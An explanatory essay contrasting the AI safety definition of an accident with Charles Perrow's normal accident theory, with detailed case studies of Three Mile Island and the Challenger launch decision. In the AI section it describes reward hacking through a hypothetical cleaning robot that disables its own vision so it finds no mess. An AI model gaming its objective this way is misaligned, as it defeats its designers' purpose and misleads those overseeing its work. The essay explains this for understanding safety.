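# What "accident" means in machine learning safety and in organizational accident theory

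## Two definitions of an accident

In artificial intelligence research, an accident is harmful behaviour by a machine learning system that its makers did not intend, a definition set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A machine learning system is software that learns a task from examples or from trial and error. Sociologists already had their own technical use of the word. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Charles Perrow argued that some disasters grow out of the structure of a complicated plant, where several failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that nobody anticipated. He called this a normal accident, and later also a system accident.

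Writers on AI risk have drawn on both definitions, sometimes treating them as the same. Both use the word "accident" for harm that nobody wanted, but they have little else in common.

### What the everyday word implies

Someone who calls an event an accident may mean that nobody intended the harm, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody is to blame for it. An event can easily fit one of these meanings but not another. A driver who sets out on bald tyres on a wet night and hits a cyclist did not intend any harm, but could well have foreseen it and is to blame.

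Lawyers have long defined accidents by both lack of intention and lack of foresight. In *What Is an Accident?*, Corfield (1913) told a medical audience that neither of the English Workmen's Compensation Acts defined "accident", so its meaning varied from case to case. The earliest definition he could find, in Stephen's *Commentaries*, covered any mishap "not expected or designed".

Ordinary speakers seem to take "accident" to mean mainly that an event was unintended. Girasek (1999), in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, reported a telephone survey of 943 American adults. Only 4% felt that people cause accidents on purpose, and 71% thought accidents were unpredictable. Yet 83% associated the word with preventability, and no more than 26% attributed accidents to fate. Accidents can be both unpredictable and preventable. For example, a householder can have the wiring checked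 without knowing which night a fire would start.

Many safety officials still distrust the word "accident". In *Accidents are not unpredictable*, Davis and Pless (2001) announced that the *British Medical Journal* would ban its inappropriate use. They argued that readers often take an accident to be a chance event or an act of God, and therefore unavoidable, but that this is not true of most injuries. There is little evidence that readers misunderstand the word this way. In *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, Girasek (2023) reviewed eleven studies from seven countries and found that between 56% and 89% of respondents saw injury-producing events as preventable even though the researchers had used the word "accident". Two of the studies replaced "accident" with "injury", and the answers did not change. All of this concerns injuries, so it is unclear how far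 it applies to harm caused by software.

The word "accident" can also imply that nobody is to blame. In 2016 the Associated Press told its journalists to avoid it for car crashes where negligence is claimed or proven, because some readers take the word as "exonerating the person responsible". Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, declined to follow, noting that its legal dictionary allows for accidents that occur through carelessness or ignorance. Perrow had earlier described a similar concern with blame in industry. He wrote that owners and managers most like to call an accident "unique", like a giant earthquake, since nobody is then liable. If they can't, they call it "discrete", meaning that one thing broke and has now been fixed.

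### How a machine learning system is trained

At the centre of a learning system is a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The model turns an input (a photograph, a question, the readings of a robot's sensors) into an output (a label, an answer, a movement). Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Engineers choose an objective function, which is a formula that gives any setting of the parameters a score, and then run a procedure that shifts the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. This is training. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $J$ for the objective function, training looks for

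$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta),$$

the setting with the highest score, or the lowest where $J$ counts errors. In practice the procedure finds a good setting and rarely the best one. What matters here is that $J$ is all the procedure has to steer by. If the engineers care about something and leave it out of $J$, it counts for nothing in the search.

In supervised learning, $J$ measures how closely the model's outputs match answers that people have supplied, such as correct transcripts of recorded speech. Reinforcement learning does without the answer sheet. An agent, which is a model that takes actions in some environment, tries things out and receives a number after each step, the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The objective is the total reward the agent can expect over $T$ steps,

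$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the many ways in which the steps may turn out.

Chatbots go through both kinds of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model, which has already learned the general patterns of language from a large body of text. They first train it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models, which is supervised learning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt, several reward signals rate the responses, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes the model's final behaviour,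 and OpenAI calls choosing the right set of signals a difficult question.

Developers train a system, test it, and then deploy it for use in the world. The inputs it meets in deployment may differ from those it met in training, a gap that researchers call distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues give the example of speech recognition systems trained on a small standard set of recordings, which do badly on noisy or accented speech and are usually overconfident about their wrong transcriptions. These errors occur even though nothing in the system has broken and the model is the same one that did well in the laboratory.

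### The machine learning definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems" when designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other implementation errors specific to machine learning. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper for their colleagues in machine learning. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligent machines, and they wanted to move it towards problems that laboratories could start experimenting on immediately. Their recurring example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective covers only the cleaning, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. Switching off its vision is a case of reward hacking,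 in which a system scores highly on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose.

The paper also words the definition in two other ways, and neither quite matches this one. The abstract attributes the harm to "poor design of real-world AI systems", which could cover much more than the learning algorithm. The overview describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind and the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". The word "unexpected" adds foresight to the main definition, which depends only on intention. That fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the paper, which describes in advance how learning systems are likely to go wrong. If a designer has read about the vase and ships the robot anyway, a broken vase is an accident under the main definition but arguably not under the overview's.

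Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents from two kinds of harm that involve an adversary. They treat it as a security problem when a criminal fools a face recognition system, and as abuse when a criminal trains a system to break into websites. "Misuse" is now the more common term for abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, sorts those risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts both reliability problems and loss of control under malfunctions. None of its chapter titles includes the word "accident".

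### Perrow's definition

Perrow published his 1981 article in the social science magazine *Society*, two years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He later condensed the theory for an encyclopedia of the social sciences. That entry, *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), describes a system accident as one in which two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in ways that designers, procedures and training could not anticipate. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system also has no slack, the trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow calls the capacity for unplanned interactions "interactive complexity" and the lack of slack "tight coupling". Such accidents are rare, but he calls them normal because they are inevitable in systems of this kind.

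Perrow counts the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as parts of a system that can fail. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, procedures and organizations that build and run it. For a nuclear plant, this includes the control room crew, the manuals, the training course and the firm that supplied the reactor. For the cleaning robot, it would include the manager who decided the robot should work while people are at their desks, the instructions for switching it off, and the person who buys the floor polish.

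Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are what Perrow called component failure accidents rather than system accidents. One part fails and the consequences follow in a sequence that engineers know about, as when a dam gives way. Perrow considered these accidents preventable. He did not count Chernobyl or the gas leak at Bhopal as system accidents, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes there.

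### Where the two definitions part

The two definitions draw the boundary of the system in different places. Amodei and colleagues look at the learning system and the designer who specified its task. Other people appear mainly as sources of feedback or as part of the robot's surroundings. Perrow counts the operators and the procedures they follow as parts of the system. He also accepted that something like a system accident could happen among a whole field of organizations, such as those disputing who should clean up a contaminated office building. The 2016 paper's survey of related research covers engineers who verify aircraft collision avoidance and philosophers who worry about superintelligence, but no researchers who study organizations.

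The definitions also differ on what has to go wrong. A machine learning accident needs only one error, while a system accident needs at least two failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. A machine learning accident can also happen while every part works to specification, as when a robot with sound motors, good sensors and correctly run training breaks the vase. Perrow would presumably class the robot's badly chosen objective as a design failure, the first item on his list. If an engineer could have traced how the harm follows from that objective, the result is a component failure accident. It becomes a system accident only if the bad objective interacts unexpectedly with some other failure, such as a faulty stop button and a night shift with nobody on duty. So the typical accident in the 2016 paper is not a system accident, though a particular one might be.

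The two definitions come with nearly opposite views of prevention. Amodei and colleagues propose a research programme on the premise that better objectives, oversight and training can reduce accidents. Perrow wrote of normal accidents in 1981 that "They cannot be prevented." He meant the class as a whole, and did not deny that engineers could stop a given sequence of failures from recurring. He described the retraining and new equipment after Three Mile Island as useful, if minor, but expected the next accident to come by another route. He thought society could abandon a dangerous system, shrink it, or redesign it with fewer hidden interactions and more slack, but could not keep the system as it is and escape accidents by trying harder. Anyone who borrows Perrow's word "normal" for an AI accident also takes on this claim, and has to show that the system has the structure his argument depends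 on.

### Four questions to put to a case

To find out which of these ideas fits a given event, one can ask:

1. Whose intention did the outcome depart from?
2. Which parts failed, if any?
3. Did anyone know of the hazard beforehand?
4. What change would have prevented the harm?

"Whose" matters because a system has designers, owners, operators and users, and they may want different things. If a burglar uses a hacking program to break into a bank, the program has done what its user wanted, and the harm to the bank is abuse. If the program also shuts down a hospital that the burglar had never thought about, the event involves both abuse and an accident.

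The words "if any" are included because a learning system can do harm when nothing is broken. If parts did fail, one has to count them and ask whether they interacted and whether an engineer could have described the interaction in advance. Judging operators' actions takes particular care because, as Perrow observed, they generally do not count as errors until someone has worked out the logic of the accident. The crew at Three Mile Island acted as they had been trained to.

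Often some people in an organization know about a hazard and others do not. For example, an engineer may have written a memo that the operators never saw. Perrow stressed that complex plants produce far more warnings than accidents, and that many warnings make sense only afterwards. He also noted that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them without checking whether other plants had both and ran without trouble. There may have been a condition C that no one noticed.

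The question with the largest financial stakes is what would have prevented the harm. The answer might be a different objective function, another test before release, a second person on the night shift, or a decision not to build the system. Investigators often have an interest in which answer they reach. Perrow wrote that if they can blame the operators, the system just needs new or better trained operators, and nobody has to overhaul the conditions in which those operators work.

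## Three Mile Island, 1979: several small failures that interacted

Early on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Perrow built his theory from this accident, which many people blamed on the operators. Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, argued that one valve had failed and that the operators had then not followed the correct procedures. Britain's energy secretary spoke of "stupid errors".

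The presidential commission that investigated the accident asked Perrow for a paper. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never given industrial accidents any thought. He came to disagree with the manufacturer, and wrote in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

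### The morning of 28 March

The reactor had two separate loops of water. The primary loop carried water through the core, which held the uranium fuel, and was pressurized enough to keep the hot water from boiling. Its heat passed to the secondary loop in the steam generators, where the secondary water boiled and the steam drove a turbine to make electricity. By removing heat from the primary loop, the secondary loop also cooled the core.

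At about 4 a.m. a mechanical or electrical failure stopped the main pumps in the secondary loop, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants. Perrow thought the trouble probably started with a faulty valve that let water into the equipment that purifies the secondary loop. The plant's staff had noticed this fault before and tried to fix it. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did too. This stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, and the plant still had to remove that heat.

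Emergency pumps started to replace the lost flow. But maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of those pumps two days earlier and had not reopened them, according to Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a teacher's summary of Perrow's book. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running, but no water was getting through. Two lights on the control panel could have alerted them, but a repair tag was hanging over one, and about eight minutes passed before anyone discovered the problem. Perrow considered this the most blatant operator error of the day, though not an important cause of the accident. One operator testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, you expect to find one or two in the wrong position at times.

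With the heat trapped, pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled it to close. The plant had installed this light after the same valve failed once before. Operators could also check the valve by taking readings from its drain pipe, but it had been leaking for weeks and those readings were no longer reliable. Four things had now gone wrong, by Perrow's account all within the first thirteen seconds: the main pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and its light.

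The emergency system then began injecting water into the primary loop at high pressure. A few minutes later the operators cut the injection back to about half. They did this because they were watching the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop that normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. The steam cushions shocks in the pipes. If the tank fills with water, which operators call "going solid", a shock may burst a pipe, so their instructors had taught them to prevent this.

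The water level in the pressurizer was rising, so the operators thought the loop had plenty of water. But the reactor was losing water through the stuck valve, and steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the pressurizer. No instrument measured how much water covered the core. The NRC explains that one had seemed unnecessary because the vessel around the core was always full during normal operation. The falling pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators turned them off. The water level in the vessel dropped and the core overheated.

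The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, until about 6:20 a.m., and about a third of the coolant escaped. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the insight of someone who had just arrived at the plant ended this phase. Perrow thought the whole core could otherwise have melted.

The operators had plenty of information, but much of it was wrong, late or hard to believe. So many alarms sounded that they had to turn some off. At one point the computer's printout ran an hour and a half behind. When the instruments showed a pressure spike, the operators "kind of wrote it off," one testified, as a possible instrument fault. That guess was reasonable, because other instruments were malfunctioning. But the spike came from a hydrogen explosion in the containment building. The hydrogen had formed when the hot metal around the fuel reacted with water.

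It took years to learn how bad the damage was. In 1981 Perrow still believed the core had been damaged without melting. Twenty years later he wrote that over half of it had melted. But very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

The machine learning definition of an accident does not apply to Three Mile Island, since the plant contained no learning system, but the operators went wrong in a way similar to a learning system with a badly chosen objective. They tried to keep the pressurizer level down because it usually told them how much water the reactor held, and they controlled the level while the core ran dry. But no designer had given them the wrong goal. They wanted to protect the reactor, and the level stopped being a good guide only because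 of a combination of failures that they didn't know about.

### Incidents, component failures and system accidents

Perrow divided a plant into four levels to decide which events count as accidents. A single valve is a *part*. A steam generator, made of many parts, is a *unit*. Several units form a *subsystem*, such as the secondary cooling loop, and the whole plant is the *system*. If a failure disrupts only a part or a unit, Perrow calls the event an *incident*, even if the plant has to shut down for repairs. An *accident* disrupts a subsystem or the whole system, and is also unintended and more than trivial. For example, it is an incident if a relief valve sticks and an alert operator isolates it, and an accident if the core melts.

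Perrow's classification depends on how far the damage spreads inside the plant, not on how many people it hurts. An event can therefore count as an accident even if it does little or no harm to the public, as at Three Mile Island. Safety devices often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, so whether an event ends as an incident or becomes an accident often depends on whether a safety device works.

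Component failure accidents and system accidents both begin with the failure of a part. The 1984 book distinguishes them by whether the failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence" or interact in a way nobody anticipated. A component failure accident can therefore involve several failures. For example, a pump might break, leaving the tank it feeds dry, and the machine that depends on the tank might then seize up. Three things have failed, but any engineer could have predicted the sequence.

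The failures in a system accident can happen at different times and can share an origin. In his 1981 article, Perrow allowed that a normal accident could have a single source if it led to further events that nobody anticipated. A disaster of any size is not a system accident unless its failures interact.

Perrow also estimated how few accidents are system accidents. According to Ohio University, the American nuclear industry filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events each year, and Perrow estimated that 90% of these were incidents and 10% accidents. He estimated that perhaps 5% or 10% of the accidents were system accidents, which works out at 15 to 30 a year, or at most one report in a hundred. These figures are rough guesses, but they show how narrow he meant the category to be, even in an industry he considered especially prone to system accidents.

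An accident can be "normal" in Perrow's sense without being frequent. He compared such accidents with death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A plant could run for forty years without a system accident and still be the kind of plant that has them. In 1981 Perrow called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare", but by 2001 he was calling them rare.

### Complexity, coupling and the chart

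Perrow argues that some systems have these accidents because they are interactively complex and tightly coupled. His 1981 article describes parts as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled,'" as though these were the same thing. His 1984 book treats them as independent properties, so a system can have one without the other.

Interactive complexity isn't a matter of how many parts a system has. An assembly line may have thousands, but the parts affect one another in the order in which the work passes along the line, and a worker can usually see where it has stopped. Perrow calls such a system linear. In a complex system, parts affect one another outside the normal sequence, often invisibly. This can happen because:

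- one component serves several subsystems, so that its failure disrupts all of them
- unrelated parts sit close together, and a fire or a leak in one damages another
- operators have to infer what is happening from indirect measurements
- nobody fully understands the process, as with some chemical reactions.

Engineers often accept this complexity because it makes a plant more efficient. For example, a chemical plant can save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but then a failure in one stage can disturb the other. Most interactions are linear even in a complex system. According to Perrow, a system in which 90% of interactions are linear is far more prone to system accidents than one in which 99% are.

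In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Operators cannot easily substitute other supplies or equipment unless the designers have planned for it. The reactor at Three Mile Island was tightly coupled even by the standards of its industry. If its steam generators lost their water supply, they could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas Perrow gives 15 minutes for one rival design and 30 for another. The design let the reactor keep running if the turbine stopped, which was a commercial advantage, but it left operators very little time to find a closed valve.

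Both properties have to be present for the theory to predict system accidents. If failures interact in a confusing way but the process is slow, people have time to work out what is going on, a point that the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* also makes. If the process is fast but linear, the trouble spreads quickly, but at least everyone understands it. Perrow plotted systems on a chart with interactions along one axis and coupling along the other, which gives four cells:

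| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam. A failure is easy to understand, but nobody can stop it from spreading. | A nuclear plant. Failures interact in hidden ways, and there is little time to respond. |
| **Loose coupling** | A post office. Problems are easy to see, and the mail can wait. | A university. Departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but a substitute can replace an absent teacher. |

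Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the same cell of his chart as nuclear plants. He placed systems by judgment and did not think their positions were fixed. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once better technology made it possible to separate aircraft into narrow lanes. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. He thought most systems avoid interactive complexity where possible and become more linear over time.

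### Safety devices and who should be in charge

People often respond to an accident by adding a safety device. Perrow accepted that safety systems, backups and good training help. But a new device also adds parts that can fail and connections that people may not foresee. The light for the relief valve was a safety improvement, and it misled the operators when they most needed to know whether the valve was open. A backup system for cooling the reactor leaked so badly that a supervisor did not trust it. Partly for this reason, he vented radioactive gas, some of which escaped into the atmosphere.

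The Fermi reactor near Detroit is a clearer example. Its builders had added pieces of zirconium sheet because a safety committee insisted on them. One piece, which did not appear on the blueprints, came loose, blocked the flow of coolant, and caused part of the fuel to melt. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, so in his terms a safety device can do harm without causing a system accident.

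Improved instructions can also cause trouble. After Three Mile Island, Babcock and Wilcox told operators of similar reactors to keep the emergency injection running. Several months later, following the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts revised them to be closer to the old ones. In Perrow's view, operators cannot always tell what kind of accident they are in, so they don't always know which instructions apply.

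Perrow also thought that such plants need two incompatible types of organization. A tightly coupled process calls for centralized control, because it moves too fast for long discussion and only people at the top can see the whole of it. But when small failures interact in strange ways, the operators closest to them have the best chance of understanding what is happening, and they need the freedom to act. He judged it difficult, "and perhaps impossible", for an organization to be centralized and decentralized at the same time. He found that most risky systems leaned towards centralization, partly because managers prefer it. The engineer Nancy Leveson and researchers of the high-reliability school, who studied organizations with good safety records, are more optimistic.

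His proposals for redesigning dangerous systems followed from this diagnosis. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that there is no engineering need to put spent fuel pools on top of reactors, where an accident in one can spread to the other. He also suggested moving plants away from cities and making companies bear the full cost of accidents. He noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient.

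*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recommends building systems out of modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others and engineers can test each module separately. Perrow thought nobody could rebuild existing nuclear plants this way, so he advised abandoning them.

### Was it a normal accident?

Most official investigators explained the accident differently from Perrow. The president's commission wrote that its major cause was "inappropriate actions" by the people operating the plant and supervising its operation, and that poor training, design and procedures had contributed to those actions. It recommended improving training and management and reorganizing the regulator.

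Consultants who studied the human errors for the NRC, however, attributed them to inadequate equipment design, information, procedures and training rather than to deficiencies in the operators. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) compared eight investigations for the US Congress and found that most blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, poor designs, and inadequate training and procedures. Almost everyone agreed with Perrow that several things had gone wrong together, but they disagreed with him about whether better management could have prevented the accident.

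The best evidence for their side comes from Perrow's own article. In November 1977 the NRC received a report by an engineer, Carlyle Michelson, that described how operators might see the pressurizer filling, cut back the emergency injection and uncover the core. Babcock and Wilcox received the report the following April, and its engineers took nine months to reply that they had considered the matter.

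In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the injection as Michelson had described. The reactor was running at only 9% of its capacity, and they found the problem before the core was damaged. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox investigated and proposed that the firm warn every plant with this equipment. His memo circulated inside the company for months without a decision. One manager finally asked another about it at the water cooler, and got an answer so vague that he couldn't tell which danger it referred to. The firm sent out the warning after Three Mile Island.

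Perrow did not think this showed a simple failure of communication. The memo had stalled partly because some of the firm's experts feared that keeping the injection on would make the pressurizer go solid. The staff also had other urgent work, including new safety standards from the NRC. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year from utilities and had no good way to analyse them.

This explains well why sensible people missed the warning, but it doesn't show that the accident was unanticipated, as the definition requires. Michelson had anticipated much of it. Perrow could reply that Michelson had not predicted the whole combination, including the closed valves and the misleading light. That is probably true, but no prediction covers every detail of an accident, so by this standard almost any accident with several causes would count as unanticipated.

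In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes Perrow's classification. Perrow held that some major accidents are inevitable for technological reasons, but Hopkins argues that management failures explain Three Mile Island. Much evidence supports this reading. The same type of relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. According to Perrow, three emergency feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island had been out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal regulations. GAO added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. In 1981 Perrow had a separate category, the "calculated risk" accident, for cases where someone knows of a danger and decides to live with it. He admitted that the category was messy, but parts of the Three Mile Island accident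 seem to belong in it.

Three Mile Island, the accident that led Perrow to his theory, does not meet his later definition of a normal accident if that definition requires people to have tried hard to prevent it. In 2012 he described a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and failures interact anyway. He used this test to exclude Fukushima, the Japanese plant that melted down in 2011, because its owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. But he had already conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents".

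Perrow replied that an accident would eventually have happened there even if everyone had tried hard. He may be right, in which case the theory could still hold without its most famous example. But his claim is about a well-run plant, and the history of a badly run one cannot establish it.

### Could the theory be wrong?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think that no evidence could refute a claim that an accident will happen eventually. However long a system has run safely, a normal accident may still happen tomorrow. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

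Three Mile Island illustrates the boundary problem. If the system is the plant, the operators met a combination of failures that nobody there had anticipated, and this was a normal accident in Perrow's sense. If the system is the American nuclear industry, including Michelson, the NRC and Davis-Besse, much of the sequence was already known, and the accident looks like a failure to pass on information. Perrow described each plant as tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the rest of the industry, which is why the warnings did not get through.

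Silvast and Kelman still think that people who design and run technology should learn the theory. They argue that even if the theory is a truism, society does not act as though it accepts it. This seems reasonable as practical advice, but defending the theory this way means giving up the claim that it explains why particular accidents happen.

Perrow did make some testable predictions. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. In 1984 he anticipated a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. By his own account, though, neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, so under his theory better management could have prevented the disasters that seemed to confirm his forecast.

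His prediction about the year 2000 was less accurate. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared widespread failures when the date changed. According to the publisher, the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* has a postscript on this problem, which he considered the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Many systems did fail, but the failures did not combine. Perrow admitted in *Accidents, Normal* that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought", though he also credited repairs made beforehand.

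A fairer test would compare many plants. Researchers could rate each one for complexity and coupling without knowing its safety record, then check whether the plants with high ratings had more accidents. Perrow cited work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and, in his view, supported his theory. This kind of study could contradict his prediction that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents, but it could not show that any particular accident was unavoidable.

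## The Challenger launch, 1986: accidents produced by organizations

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launching from Florida, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The operators at Three Mile Island had faced a combination of failures that they couldn't make sense of, but engineers at NASA and its contractor had known about the weak joint for more than eight years, and several of the contractor's engineers had argued against the launch the night before.

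Challenger became a standard case for the idea that an organization can produce an accident while its members do their jobs more or less as usual. Writers often confuse this idea with Perrow's separate idea of a system accident.

### The damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed the joint between one case and the next, and putty shielded them from the hot gas. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, had adapted the design from an Air Force rocket that had one ring per joint, and added the second as a backup.

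The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the problem to this design. In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a case with water and found that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed, but the commission found no reply to either.

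In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", NASA's label for a part that has no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so senior officials signed a waiver. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

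Neither organization had expected hot gas to touch the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one. When a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, Thiokol calculated that the gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with a simulated burn of 0.095 inches still sealed. On the basis of this 0.005-inch margin, Marshall's staff recorded that the damage was no reason to delay later launches.

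Meanwhile, a safety test was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty, and during launch these holes focused jets of hot gas onto the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged ring in the joints between cases, but after NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half did. Engineers on both sides understood the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring.

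In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the main ring in two of the joints between cases, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found black grease behind the ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the same thing might happen on the next flight. It called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable". Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

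After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that the main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had begun to burn the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required a reason for each later flight to go ahead with the problem unresolved. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it might be wrong for the other joints too. Mulloy replied that the old, weaker leak test had missed a ring that was never able to seal, and that the stronger test would catch such a ring.

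### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with NASA. That evening their vice-president, Robert Lund, presented their recommendation not to launch below 53°F, because they had no experience of colder flights.

Participants told the commission that George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

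Comparing all the flights would have helped him but would not have settled the matter. In the table the commission later published, all four flights with joints colder than 65°F had burned or heated rings, as did 10 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. But all four cold flights took place after NASA raised the leak test pressure, and 8 of the 11 warmer flights after that change also had damage.

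Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his "engineering hat". Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of it.

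Lund said afterwards that he had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night he tried to prove that it would fail and could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, since five of the joints held the next morning.

The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the rings, because he thought the issue belonged at his level and that he had resolved it. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference. The joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

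### Normalization of deviance

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the commission concluded that the accident was predictable and that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had failed to prevent it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her own investigation in 1986 and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* ten years later. By her account, the commission's findings of production pressure and broken rules suggested that "amorally calculating managers" had caused the accident, and the press turned this explanation into conventional wisdom. Vaughan concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

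She called the process behind the mistake the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In her account, engineers repeatedly noticed damage, formally acknowledged it as a risk, reviewed the evidence and declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Each decision made sense given the one before it, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. People mostly followed the procedures, including the one for waiving a requirement. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, production pressures, poor communication and workplace culture help such departures from the rules take hold.

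This helps explain the teleconference. Mulloy and Hardy thought Thiokol was abandoning, at the last minute and without new numbers, a judgment that both organizations had made many times. They did not think they were gambling with the lives of the seven crew members.

Mistake and misconduct are harder to separate than Vaughan's conclusion suggests. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the rings, and that the records of the pre-flight reviews would show it. The commission found that the reviews for this flight did not mention them. Vaughan attributes such omissions largely to the structure of the organization, in which reports lose detail as they pass upwards, which she called structural secrecy. She may be right, but it is hard to tell from an omission whether the author forgot the subject, considered it closed, or preferred not to raise it.

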